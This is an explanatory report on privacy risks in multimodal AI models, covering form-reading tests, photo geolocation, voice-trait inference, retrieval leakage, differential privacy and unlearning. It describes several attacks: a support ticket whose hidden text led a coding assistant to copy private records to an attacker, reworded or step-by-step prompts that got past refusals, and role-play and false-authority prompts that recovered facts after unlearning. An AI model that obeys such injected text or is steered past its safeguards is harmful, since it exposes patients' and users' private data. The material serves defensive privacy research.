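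In large pretrained models, pairing has not produced a comparable signal. Matched tests give at most 0.535 for CLIP, 0.530 for the vision-language models on ScienceQA and 0.524 for the two best-matched audio datasets. Dong and colleagues take their low scores as a sign of strong privacy, but a stronger attack might find more, as one did in the OLMo experiment. To isolate the effect of pairing, a researcher would need to train otherwise identical models on the same reports with and without their scans, then attack both with equally good references. Until then, a hospital has good reason to treat fine-tuning on scans and exact reports as a higher membership risk, but there is no good evidence that pairing alone makes a large pretrained model leak more.

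## What models disclose from the images, recordings and files they are given

A model can disclose private information that was never in its training data, because people supply that information when they use the model. If a hospital clerk uploads a photograph of an admission form, the model can read out the insurance number on it. It may infer the patient's neighbourhood from a picture of them at home, even if no address is visible. If the model is connected to the hospital's store of scans, it may also fetch another patient's report. These disclosures do not depend on memorization, so cleaning the training data or training with differential privacy would not prevent them.

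### Numbers on a form

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how readily vision-language models read out personal details. Its test set, MM-Privacy, has about 13,500 samples based on job applications, loan applications, US work-permission forms and simple tables. The forms contain invented email addresses, telephone numbers and social security numbers.

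In the disclosure test, the model receives a form and a request for a detail on it. In the retention test, the researchers first fine-tune the model on 1,000 images with descriptions that state the personal details, then show it a different image and ask for a number from its memory. Both tests phrase the request in five ways:

- asking for the detail directly
- asking for a caption that uses it
- asking a question about the document
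- asking the model to rephrase a sentence with the detail in it
- asking the model to classify the image, with the detail as the name of the class

Every run also included an instruction inviting the model to decline on privacy grounds. The table shows the disclosure results for social security numbers.

| Model | Direct request: disclosed | Direct request: refused | Caption: disclosed | Caption: refused |
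|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2 | 76% | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| xGen-Phi3 | 36% | 5% | 35% | 0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 23% | 57% | 7% | 80% |
| PaliGemma | 22% | 0% | 33% | 2% |
| GPT-4V | 5% | 95% | 10% | 85% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 100% | 5% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A low disclosure rate can mean that a model refuses requests or that it reads text in images poorly. PaliGemma almost never refused, yet it gave the right number in only 22% of direct requests, and Chen and colleagues note that most of the open models had trouble recognizing text in images. GPT-4o's disclosures and refusals of social security numbers add up to exactly 100% in four of the five tasks, so in those tasks it read the number correctly whenever it answered, and only refusal prevented disclosure.

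The 76% for Idefics2 may partly reflect behaviour that the researchers had just trained into the model. The same figure appears elsewhere in the study as the result after fine-tuning on the 1,000 descriptions, and other training methods changed it to 40% or 85%. The GPT-4o figures are all multiples of 5%, so each may be based on as few as 20 images. All nine models date from 2023 or 2024, so their percentages are a poor guide to the models people use now.

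In the retention test, Idefics2 produced a social security number from its fine-tuning data in 15% of direct requests, while LLaVA 1.5 never did. A random nine-digit number would match one of the 1,000 stored numbers about once in a million attempts, so Idefics2 must have memorized the numbers it produced. A longer warning to look out for private content raised LLaVA 1.6's refusals of direct requests to 100% in both tests. With the same warning, Idefics2 still disclosed the social security number on the form 88% of the time.

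### Is repeating a document a leak?

Chen and colleagues count every correct reading as a privacy failure, even when the person asking supplied the form. They argue that reading out a number counts as processing personal data, which European law allows only on a legal basis such as the person's consent. They add that OpenAI's usage rules forbid soliciting identity numbers, and that a provider may share a model's answers with its contractors.

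The legal part of this argument is weak. Consent is only one of six legal bases for processing personal data under the GDPR, and the US identity-theft law quoted in support covers people who intend to commit a further crime. A clerk who already has the form learns nothing new when the model repeats a number from it. A blind patient who photographs a hospital letter needs the model to disclose its contents, which the test counts as a failure.

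A better way to judge such cases is contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its context, not on whether that kind of information is secret. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe a flow by five things: the sender, the person the information is about, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. A patient may properly give an insurance number to a clerk for billing. If the clerk then passes it to a neighbour, the recipient and the terms have changed.

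When the clerk uses a chatbot, the new recipient is the company that runs it. The company receives the form when the clerk uploads it, and the form may stay in its records even if the chatbot refuses the request. According to Mireshghallah and Li, Anthropic announced in 2025 that it would keep consumer chats for five years instead of 30 days unless users opted out of training, and a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted.

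The answer itself leaks private information if it reaches people who did not have access to the form. For example, the clerk may paste a caption into a public web page, or an assistant in voice mode may speak a diagnosis aloud in a waiting room. The model usually has no information about where its answer will go. Still, GPT-4o's behaviour is hard to defend on any theory of privacy, because it refused every direct request for a social security number but complied with 60% of requests to put the number in a caption, although the form and the person asking were the same.

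### Where a photograph was taken

Removing the GPS coordinates that phones often attach to photographs does not hide the location from a model that can recognize architecture, vegetation, road signs and even local types of rubbish bin. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, tested models on 500 photographs they had taken in California, many staged as selfies or snapshots of homes. Because the photographs were new, the models had to infer the locations and could not rely on memorized pictures. The researchers called a guess precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the true location, the limit that California's privacy law uses to define precise location.

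| Who guessed | Photographs answered | Median error on those | Precise guesses, share of all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.0% | 30.0 km | 5.3% |
| People without special experience | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |

Median error makes models that skip hard photographs look more accurate than they are. GPT-4o had the lowest median error, but it gave an answer for only about one photograph in eight, and over the whole set it did no better than the people recruited online. Its refusals were also easy to overcome. When Luo and colleagues had it work through the visual clues before answering, it gave an answer for 74% of the photographs it had previously declined and placed 11.6% of them precisely.

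On average, the share of precise location guesses was about 11 percentage points lower for pictures of private homes with no person in them than for pictures of people in public settings. This is somewhat reassuring, because exposing a home address has more lasting consequences.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in October and November 2026 for *Where or Who?*. Gemini-3.8-Flash located 24.3% of 4,536 Flickr photographs to within 1 km, and GPT-6.1-Sol located 17.2%. The photographs and the distance limit differ from those in the Californian test, so comparing the results does not show how much models have improved.

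Flickr photographs may also have been in these models' training data, together with their coordinates. If the models were recalling those coordinates, many of their guesses should be almost exact. But only about 0.5% were within 10 metres, compared with 14% for a specialized search tool whose database still contained 467 of the test photographs. The models may have recognized places from other pictures of them, but they could do that with new photographs too.

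In a second test, Gemini-3.8-Flash located 348 of 5,000 street-view pictures (7.0%) to within 1 km. It probably read some of these locations rather than inferring them, because 274 of the 5,000 pictures had GPS coordinates printed on them. Reading these could account for up to 274 of the 348. Anyone who wants to hide a picture's location from a model should check for printed text before looking for visual clues such as vegetation.

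Jiang and colleagues found that specialized tools often matched a test photograph to others by the same photographer. This had helped the tools outscore general models on the usual benchmarks and seem more dangerous. When the researchers removed those photographers' pictures from the leading tool's database, its success within 1 km on Flickr fell to 12.1%, compared with 25.1% when they removed the same number of pictures mostly at random. The 12.1% is half of Gemini's score, so a stalker gains little from specialized software if the victim has posted nothing else. For someone who has posted many pictures with locations, the matching is itself a privacy risk.

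Stalkers could use locations inferred in this way, and Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* warns that social media platforms and other companies might make money from the same information.

#### How much detail suits the picture

Naming the landmark in a holiday photograph is helpful, but giving the address of a private house may endanger someone. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, tested whether four small open models could make this distinction. Human annotators had decided whether a model should give the exact place, only the city or country, or less than that for each picture. The models chose the right level for 28–47% of the pictures, compared with a third expected from random choice. Qwen3.5-4B gave too much detail for 44% of the pictures, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave too little for 37%.

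The models' internal representations contained more information about the right level than their answers showed. A simple classifier applied to these representations before the model began to answer identified the right level 54–59% of the time. Using such a prediction to adjust the representations while the model answered raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 47% to 58.5%.

In the benchmark, the right level depends only on the picture, which leaves out part of Nissenbaum's theory. A photograph of a house doesn't show who is asking about it. An answer that would be harmless if the owner asked would be dangerous if the person asking were a former partner whom the owner is avoiding.

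### What a voice gives away

A recording carries information about the speaker besides the words. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 audio language models on judging eight traits from the sound of a voice. Most of the 22,064 clips came from public lectures, with labels taken from the speakers' published biographies. The rest came from existing datasets. Wrong answers and refusals both count against accuracy.

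| Trait | Nine open models, average | Four closed models, average | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.9% | 65.9% | 96.4% |
| Health | 42.9% | 40.4% | 49.6% |
| Age | 30.5% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Social stratum | 26.6% | 25.3% | 47.2% |
| Accent | 25.9% | 28.1% | 54.1% |
| Income | 25.9% | 16.7% | 61.2% |
| Weight | 25.0% | 15.9% | 43.8% |
| Education | 14.5% | 10.5% | 58.3% |

Gender is the only trait that nearly every model identifies easily. In the federated speech experiment described earlier, sex was the hardest trait to identify, but that attacker saw only changes to the weights, whereas these models receive the voice itself. The closed models have a lower average largely because GPT-4o-Audio refused 63% of the gender questions and answered only 4% correctly. The automated judge counted the remaining third as neither refusals nor correct answers, so some may have been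 evasions.

The health result does not show that a general audio model can diagnose a patient from a dictated note. The clips are of coughs, laughter, sighs and similar sounds, not speech, and the published examples are of a healthy person and an ill one. No model was right more than half the time, which is no better than guessing if those are the only two categories and they are equally common.

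The results for income and education are harder to explain. Qwen3-Omni-Flash was right about education in 58% of cases, while most of the open models were below 13%. A model might score well only because its default answer is common in the data, so Wang and colleagues gave the models empty recordings to find their defaults. Qwen3-Omni-Flash's answers differed greatly from its defaults when it received a real voice, which suggests that it was using the sound. Weaker models such as MERaLION gave nearly the same answers with or without a voice.

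The researchers also tested the models on transcripts alone. Accuracy fell far below the results with sound, and even below random guessing. The researchers conclude that the information comes from the voice. The comparison supports this for gender. However, a model that learned nothing from the words and guessed should still score at chance. Some models probably declined to guess, and each refusal counts as an error. The test may therefore understate how much the words reveal about income or education.

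Instructing models not to speculate about personal traits helped much more for some traits than for others. Across six models, the average refusal rate rose from 28% to almost 100% for income but stayed below 1% for gender. A hospital can get more reliable protection by giving the language model only a transcript, as in the first section's MedASR example, though the model still receives whatever the clinician said.

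### Pictures and captions in a retrieval store

When an assistant searches a store of images, its answers can reveal what the store contains. An outsider who has a patient's scan might try to find out whether a clinic has it on file, or what the clinic's radiologist wrote about it. The retriever makes both easier because it looks for the closest match to the submitted scan, which would be the clinic's own copy if it has one.

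*ImageAuditor* (2026) tests whether a particular picture is in the retrieval store. One part of each query leads the retriever to select the picture if it is there, and another leads the model to reveal what it has received, for example by describing each retrieved image. The attacker scores the evidence from several queries, sorts the scores into groups and combines only some of them. The method also works on assistants that answer by generating a picture. Because the retrieved picture is part of the model's input, the method does not have to detect a faint trace in the weights. As with tests on a model's weights, a fair comparison needs similar scans from the same archive that are not in the store.

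*Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?* (2026) measures how often a model returns the stored caption when an attacker submits the matching picture. In the most exposed setting, it returned the caption word for word 83.5% of the time. That rate applies only to pictures in the store, not to random pictures an attacker might try. The attack can work even with an altered copy of a stored picture.

The rate depends heavily on how well the caption fits the picture, because of how the system chooses what to show the model:

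1. The retriever fetches the 20 stored items closest to the query.
2. A second component, the reranker, scores how well each item's text matches the submitted picture.
3. The system passes the best five to the model with their captions.

A caption such as "follow-up, see previous letter" may not match its scan well enough to reach the last step, while a full description probably will. Leakage generally rose when the system passed on nearly all 20 items, although the model had more text to search through. Passing on fewer items therefore reduces leakage, but protects the most informative reports least. Checking at each query whether the user may open the stored report, as described in the section on pipelines, addresses the cause.

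### Instructions hidden in a file

Prompt injection can also come from an image or recording that contains instructions the user did not write and may not notice. The model processes the file together with the user's request and cannot reliably tell which parts to follow and which only to read. If it follows these instructions, it may disclose confidential material from the conversation or from connected software. Mireshghallah and Li cite the programmer Simon Willison's observation that the danger is greatest when an assistant has access to private data, receives content from strangers and can send information out. They describe a case in which text in a support ticket led a coding assistant with broad database privileges to copy private records into the ticket, where the attacker could read them. An organization can prevent this kind of leak by removing any one of the three capabilities,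 for example by letting the assistant read outside files only in sessions with no access to patient records.

### Where research effort should go

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have concentrated on the wrong privacy problems. They collected 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and used GPT-4.1 to sort them by the kind of incident they address.

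| Kind of incident | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Leakage of training data | 48.4% |
| Exposure of chats through the provider | 43.6% |
| Inferring traits or locations from supplied data | 5.8% |
| Leakage through retrieved documents, connected tools and agents | 2.0% |
| Gathering scattered public facts about a person | 0.2% |

They consider word-for-word copying of pretraining data an overrated threat, especially for text that appeared in that data fewer than four times. They point instead to harms that take no special skill to cause. In one example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a hidden comment on a web page, and pets' names are common answers to password-recovery questions. They also cite 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok that became publicly searchable after users clicked a share button.

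The evidence in earlier sections largely supports them for documents that a large model trained on only once. This section, by contrast, covers tests of attacks that anyone with a chatbot account and a photograph can try.

Their count is less convincing as proof that researchers have misplaced their effort. The first category is much broader than memorization, since it includes differential privacy, unlearning and theft of the model itself. The second consists largely of work on encryption, federated learning and running models on users' own devices, which addresses one of the problems they consider urgent. The count also begins in 2016, years before people could upload photographs to chatbots, so a ten-year average will understate recent interest in newer risks. The share of papers on a problem also does not show how much harm another paper would prevent.

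Researchers also have good reason to keep studying what models retain, because a hospital cannot recall a model file once others have downloaded it. It can correct faulty retrieval permissions the same day it finds them, and it can switch off a connected tool, but it has to know what a model's weights may disclose before releasing them. Mireshghallah and Li themselves accept that memorization during fine-tuning is a real and understudied risk. They cite work in which fine-tuning raised memorization rates from at most 5% to 60–75%. Hospitals are also most likely to use their own patients' records during fine-tuning.

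## Limiting and removing what a model retains

Researchers can test most defences only against the attacks they already know. Differential privacy instead limits how much a trained model can depend on any one record. This limit applies to anything an attacker computes from the model, even if they have the weights and use a method nobody has invented yet.

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible models,

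Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which that limit fails.

### The limit on membership tests

A limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition:

1. Let D contain a patient's report, and let D′ be the same dataset without it.
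2. Let S be all the models for which a test would call the report a member. The chance that training on D produces such a model is the test's true-positive rate (TPR). The chance that training on D′ does so is its false-positive rate (FPR).
3. Putting these two rates into the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most about 0.74% of members. If δ is negligible, the likelihood ratio from the section on language models also cannot exceed e^ε. In that section, a ratio of 7.4 was still weak evidence of membership in a large archive.

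The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, a common choice in experiments, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula no longer limits an attack's true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is 0.1%.

Ordinary training may already leak less than a strict differential privacy budget would allow. In the OLMo experiment, the attack with a perfect reference identified 3.8% of the documents inserted once, at a false-positive rate of 1%, while a budget of ε = 2 would allow up to 7.4%. However, the 3.8% is an average for one attack, whereas the differential privacy limit also holds for better attacks and for the most unusual records.

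### Clipping, noise and the running total

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes each step of training:

1. The software draws a random batch and computes a separate gradient for each record.
2. It measures the length of each gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and scales down any that exceed a fixed limit C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise in proportion to C to every entry of the sum.
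4. It updates the weights and adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

The two patients in the federated-learning example had gradients of (12, 6, 2, 2) and (−4, −1, 0, −1), where the last entry is for the bias. These gradients have lengths of 13.7 and 4.2. If the clipping limit C is 5, the first shrinks to about (4.4, 2.2, 0.7, 0.7) and the second is unchanged. Clipping alone does not hide the first patient's data, because dividing the other unrounded entries by the bias entry still recovers the patient's values of 6, 3 and 1. But it prevents any patient from moving the sum by more than 5, so the developer knows how much noise is needed to mask one patient's contribution.

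Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 times C, which would be 3.1 in this example. The two clipped gradients add up to only (0.4, 1.2, 0.7, −0.3), so the noise would obscure them. With half a million patients, whatever their gradients had in common would add up to much more, while the noise would stay the same. Private training therefore needs very large batches, and VaultGemma's held about 518,000 sequences of text.

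The simplest way to track total privacy loss is to add up the ε of every step, but over VaultGemma's 100,000 steps that would greatly overstate the loss. Google's accounting also factors in the random sampling. Given the size of the dataset, any one sequence appeared in roughly one step in 25,000, or about four steps in the whole run.

### One patient in three records

The definition protects one record, but a multimodal dataset may hold several about the same person. Suppose a patient appears in a photograph, a caption and a voice recording, which the developer stores as three records, each protected with ε = 2. Adding the photograph to the dataset can make an outcome up to e² times as likely. Adding the caption can multiply this by e² again, and so can adding the recording. For the whole person the factor is e² × e² × e² = e⁶, or about 403:

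TPR ≤ 403 × 0.1% ≈ 40%

The maximum chance of detecting that the patient is in the data has risen from 0.74% to about 40%. A fourth record would remove this limit at the same false-positive rate. These are worst-case limits, and *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes that tighter ones are known for DP-SGD.

The same paper describes a better solution, which is to treat each person as the unit of privacy by averaging all of that person's gradients and clipping the average. A hospital can do this because its scans, reports and recordings carry a patient number, but someone who collects pictures from the web usually can't. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out that a photograph may concern the person who took it, the people in it and the owner of the house behind them. Grouping pictures by the people in them might require face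 recognition, which creates its own privacy problem.

### What VaultGemma guarantees and costs

When Google released VaultGemma, it was the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. But copies of a sequence count as separate records, and some documents entered the training data up to seven times. For a short document with seven copies, adding the ε for each copy gives 14, which is too high to limit anything in practice. The guarantee also does not cover the tokenizer test described earlier, because the model uses Gemma's tokenizer, which Google built without differential privacy.

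Actual leakage appears to be far below these limits. Google ran the 50-token test on about a million training samples and also counted continuations that differed from the original text by up to 10%. It found no matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model had some. However, this test misses short details such as telephone numbers.

Differentially private training makes a model less capable. In the table below, the first three rows come from Google's own tests. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), in which each model wrote encyclopedia articles and was scored on the share of its claims that the real articles supported.

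| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Supported claims, science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Supported claims, articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

Gemma 3 is a newer design, so privacy does not explain the whole gap. Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but is twice the size, scored about 50% on both kinds of article. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which predates the articles.

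Ramesh and colleagues also tried to teach a small model invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. The method is partly meant to prevent such learning, and a procedure that cannot learn a telephone number from one patient's note also cannot learn a rare side effect from one note. But the private models gave wrong facts instead of leaving them out, which is dangerous in a discharge summary. A developer who monitored only the loss could miss the problem, because privately fine-tuned models often predicted the articles' text better than the ordinary model while getting more facts wrong.

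### Private fine-tuning

Pretraining privately is expensive, so a hospital is more likely to start from a public model and use DP-SGD only when fine-tuning on its own notes. This protects the notes but not the data used to train the public model. The model may also learn very little from private fine-tuning. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on articles about AI, the share of its claims that were supported rose from 32.9% to 37.7% without differential privacy but fell to 31.6% with it, at ε = 8.

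In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection such a budget gives in practice. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model in four ways and attacked it with RMIA, the rival to LiRA mentioned earlier, using a reference model trained on similar data. The table shows the attack's AUCs.

| What the developer trains | Unfamiliar text, no privacy | Unfamiliar text, ε = 8 | Text like the pretraining data, no privacy | Text like the pretraining data, ε = 8 |
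|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Only the last layer | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 0.93 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| An added prefix | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The definition alone would allow an AUC of up to 0.9997 at ε = 8, so the measured protection is much stronger than what is guaranteed. Marek and colleagues conclude that text resembling the pretraining data is more exposed. This is true on average, but the last-layer results show the opposite.

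These figures are approximate. Ignoring δ, the highest AUC the definition permits is e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or 0.525 at the study's strictest setting of ε = 0.1. Several of the AUCs reported at that setting are well above this limit, which should be impossible if the privacy accounting and the test data are both sound.

### Private training with images

Few methods cover images and text together. *Bodhi VLM* (2026) describes two image models trained from scratch on web images with ε = 8. ViP learned from images alone and reached 55.7% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. DP-Cap learned by captioning images and reached 65.8%, though it also used a larger collection. *Dual-Priv Pruning* (2025) proposes a more efficient way to fine-tune multimodal language models privately.

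Ngong, Reza and Near (2026), in *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, avoid changing the weights at all. A vision-language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, but an attacker could then ask it about those examples. The researchers instead compute a private summary of them:

1. They divide hundreds of images, each with a question and an answer, into groups so that every example appears in only one.
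2. They run each group through the model and record the internal values that the examples produce.
3. They clip these values, average them over the groups and add noise once.
4. When a user asks a question, the software inserts the noisy average into the model in place of some of its own internal values.

Since the noise is already in the average, further questions use no more of the budget. On questions that blind people had asked about their photographs, accuracy was 35% without examples, 55% with an ordinary average and 50% with a private one at ε = 1, so the method kept about three quarters of the benefit. It does not protect the picture a user submits with a question. A patient with three examples in different groups would have ε = 3, which raises the limit at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 0.27% to 2%.

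None of these image methods covers recordings.

### Deduplication, scrubbing and altered voices

Removing duplicates takes little computation and does not add noise. Because repeated records are much easier to detect and extract, keeping only one copy weakens both membership inference and extraction. When a developer trains with differential privacy, it also prevents a record's privacy budget from being multiplied by the number of copies. But software that compares only text will not recognize a dictated note, its transcript and a scan of the printed letter as copies of the same information. Deduplication also does little against model inversion, which relies on what many different pictures of a person have in common.

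Scrubbing means masking names, numbers and other personal details before training. It prevents the extraction of whatever it masks, but it has to work in every modality. Suppose three tools each find 99% of patients' names, one in text, one printed on scans and one spoken in recordings. If their mistakes are independent, about 3% of patients will still have their name exposed in at least one of the three. *Bodhi VLM* mentions VisShield, a tool that uses a vision-language model to find and mask patients' details in medical images.

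Masking identifiers does not hide a person completely. *How to DP-fy Your Data* notes that a photograph of someone's kitchen can reveal private information even with the faces blurred. Masking also gives little protection against membership inference, because an attacker who holds the original report can mask it in the same way and test whether the masked copy was in the training data.

Voice anonymization changes how a speaker sounds while keeping the words. This should make it harder to match a recording to a known speaker or to infer age and sex from the sound. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (2026) recommends it for the audio in multimodal systems and warns that age and sex leaked from a voice can help to identify someone whose other data is protected. An altered recording can still contain the patient's name, and it may keep the accent or signs of a speech disorder, both of which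 leaked from the speech updates described earlier. A scrubbed transcript is safer for dictated notes, and altering the voice makes more sense when the developer needs the sound itself.

### Filters and trained refusals

An output filter checks an answer before the user receives it. It can stop an accidental leak, such as another patient's telephone number in a discharge note, if it detects the number. It may miss a number that the model spells out in words or draws in a picture. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filter. A filter that blocks exact copies of training text can also help an attacker, because the blocked answer confirms that the text was in the training data.

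Developers can also edit a model so that it refuses requests involving sensitive personal data. In *Defeating Cerberus*, Zhang, Akkus and colleagues (2025) do this for vision-language models without further training. They compare the model's internal values on sentences with and without personal information to find the pattern that corresponds to the concept of sensitive personal data, then edit the weights linked to that pattern. The edits affect only the language model component, so they should work whether the personal data appears in text or in an image.

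In tests with scanned emails, tables of personal details and invented identity documents, the edited models refused 93.3% of requests on average, with little effect on unrelated tasks. The edit mainly stops models from reading details in images supplied to them. If each rewording of a request had an independent 6.7% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one success. The edit also can't distinguish a thief's request from that of a blind patient who needs a hospital letter read aloud.

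Switching off the parts of a model that handle personal data leaves even more leakage in place. Dong and colleagues found that their models process private facts in middle layers that are largely shared across languages, then convert them to a particular language in layers near the end. Switching off both the shared and the language-specific neurons reduced leakage by only 23.3–31.6%.

### Retraining and its approximations

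When a patient withdraws consent after training, the developer needs to remove what the model learned from that patient's records, which is called unlearning. The exact method is to delete the records in every modality and train the model again without them, but this is usually too expensive for a large pretrained model. A hospital that fine-tuned a public model can more easily repeat just the fine-tuning, if it has kept the rest of the data. Even then, copies of the old model may remain in use elsewhere, and the new model may learn the same facts from another document.

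Differential privacy reduces the need to retrain a model when someone withdraws their data. If the privacy budget ε is small for each person, the model is already similar to one trained without that person. This guarantee weakens as more people withdraw, because their budgets add up.

Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the data to be forgotten. A gentler method called NPO penalizes the unwanted answers relative to the original model. Researchers often test both on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They train a model on the full set, try to remove some authors, and compare the result with a model trained without them.

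*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports such a comparison for removing 10% of the authors. The scores measure how closely the models' answers match the wording of the original answers, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Authors to forget | Authors to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Retrained without the authors | 40.2 | 88.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.4 | 11.4 |
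| NPO | 38.4 | 67.3 |

The retrained model scores 40.2 for authors it was never trained on, because it can guess the form of an answer and sometimes its content. The target should therefore be about 40, not zero. Gradient ascent pushes the score below this target and ruins the rest of the model. An attacker can also use an unusually low score to identify which records the developer tried to remove.

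The damage that unlearning does to a model can be hard to notice on standard tests. Ko, Just and Fleming (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for questions that the original model could answer but the unlearned one could not. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of the test questions.

### Facts recovered after unlearning

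In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on TOFU and removed two authors with four different methods. A second language model then wrote prompts to recover the answers to 40 questions about these authors and revised the prompts that failed. It used eight approaches, including role-play, false claims of authority and partly completed sentences. A third model scored how much of the original answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. Microsoft Research publicized the study on November 30, 2026, in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026).

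| Method | How it works | Forget Quality | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Penalizes the unwanted answers | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | A simpler version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | Also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | Redirects the model's internal representations | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | | | 87.5% |

Forget Quality measures how closely a model's behaviour on the forgotten questions resembles that of a model trained without them, with 1 as the best score. Because the score comes from a statistical test, a high score on only 40 questions may just mean that the test had too little data to detect a difference.

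The success rates do not reliably measure how much the models retained, because Gupta and colleagues compare them with the model before unlearning but not with one that never trained on the two authors. As the retrained model in the previous table shows, an answer can overlap with the original through guessing alone, and a threshold of 0.2 is easy to pass. In their main example, an attack on the SimNPO model recovers the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti as Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name. When a person checked the judge's decisions on ten replies, three were wrong, and in two of those the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak.

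The study shows that a model with high Forget Quality can still be vulnerable to attack, but it gives weaker evidence that the model retained the original facts. Running the same attacks on a model retrained without those facts would show how many successes come from guessing.

The researchers also asked the questions in seven other languages and found leaks in only 2.95% of replies. They counted a reply as a leak if it shared enough words with a reference answer, and no reply in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese did. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Japanese would share hardly any words with them, so this result may be a poor measure of what the models could reveal in other languages.

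### Hidden or removed

Looking inside a model gives better evidence of what it retains. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes Anthropic's study of 23 models from which developers had tried to remove hacking knowledge. Some scored close to 25% on four-option questions, about the score expected from guessing. The researchers then ignored the letters A to D and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

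For two of the unlearning methods, questions about hacking shifted the model's internal values in one consistent direction. When the researchers cancelled this shift, the correct answer ranked first for 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%. Cancelling the shift added no facts about hacking, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Many other tests train the unlearned model a little further and check whether the knowledge returns. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models treated with gradient ascent or NPO quickly relearned the forgotten text. However, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that some tests teach the model the answers again. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided this problem by retraining models on some of the removed facts and testing them on others that could not be deduced from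 the first group. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

An attacker may be able to recover forgotten knowledge without any training. Users often compress a model by rounding its weights, and *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* describes experiments in which this restored much of what the model had forgotten. A likely reason is that unlearning changes many weights only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.32 and the user rounds to one decimal place, the change disappears. Developers should therefore test the compressed versions as well as the original.

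Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that a model may also be able to infer a removed fact from related facts it retains. For example, a model that no longer states a patient's diagnosis might still state that the patient takes insulin, which suggests diabetes. They propose removing the supporting facts too, which is more thorough but requires the developer to find them. With multimodal data, the developer must also search the images and recordings, because a fact removed through one modality can remain available through another.

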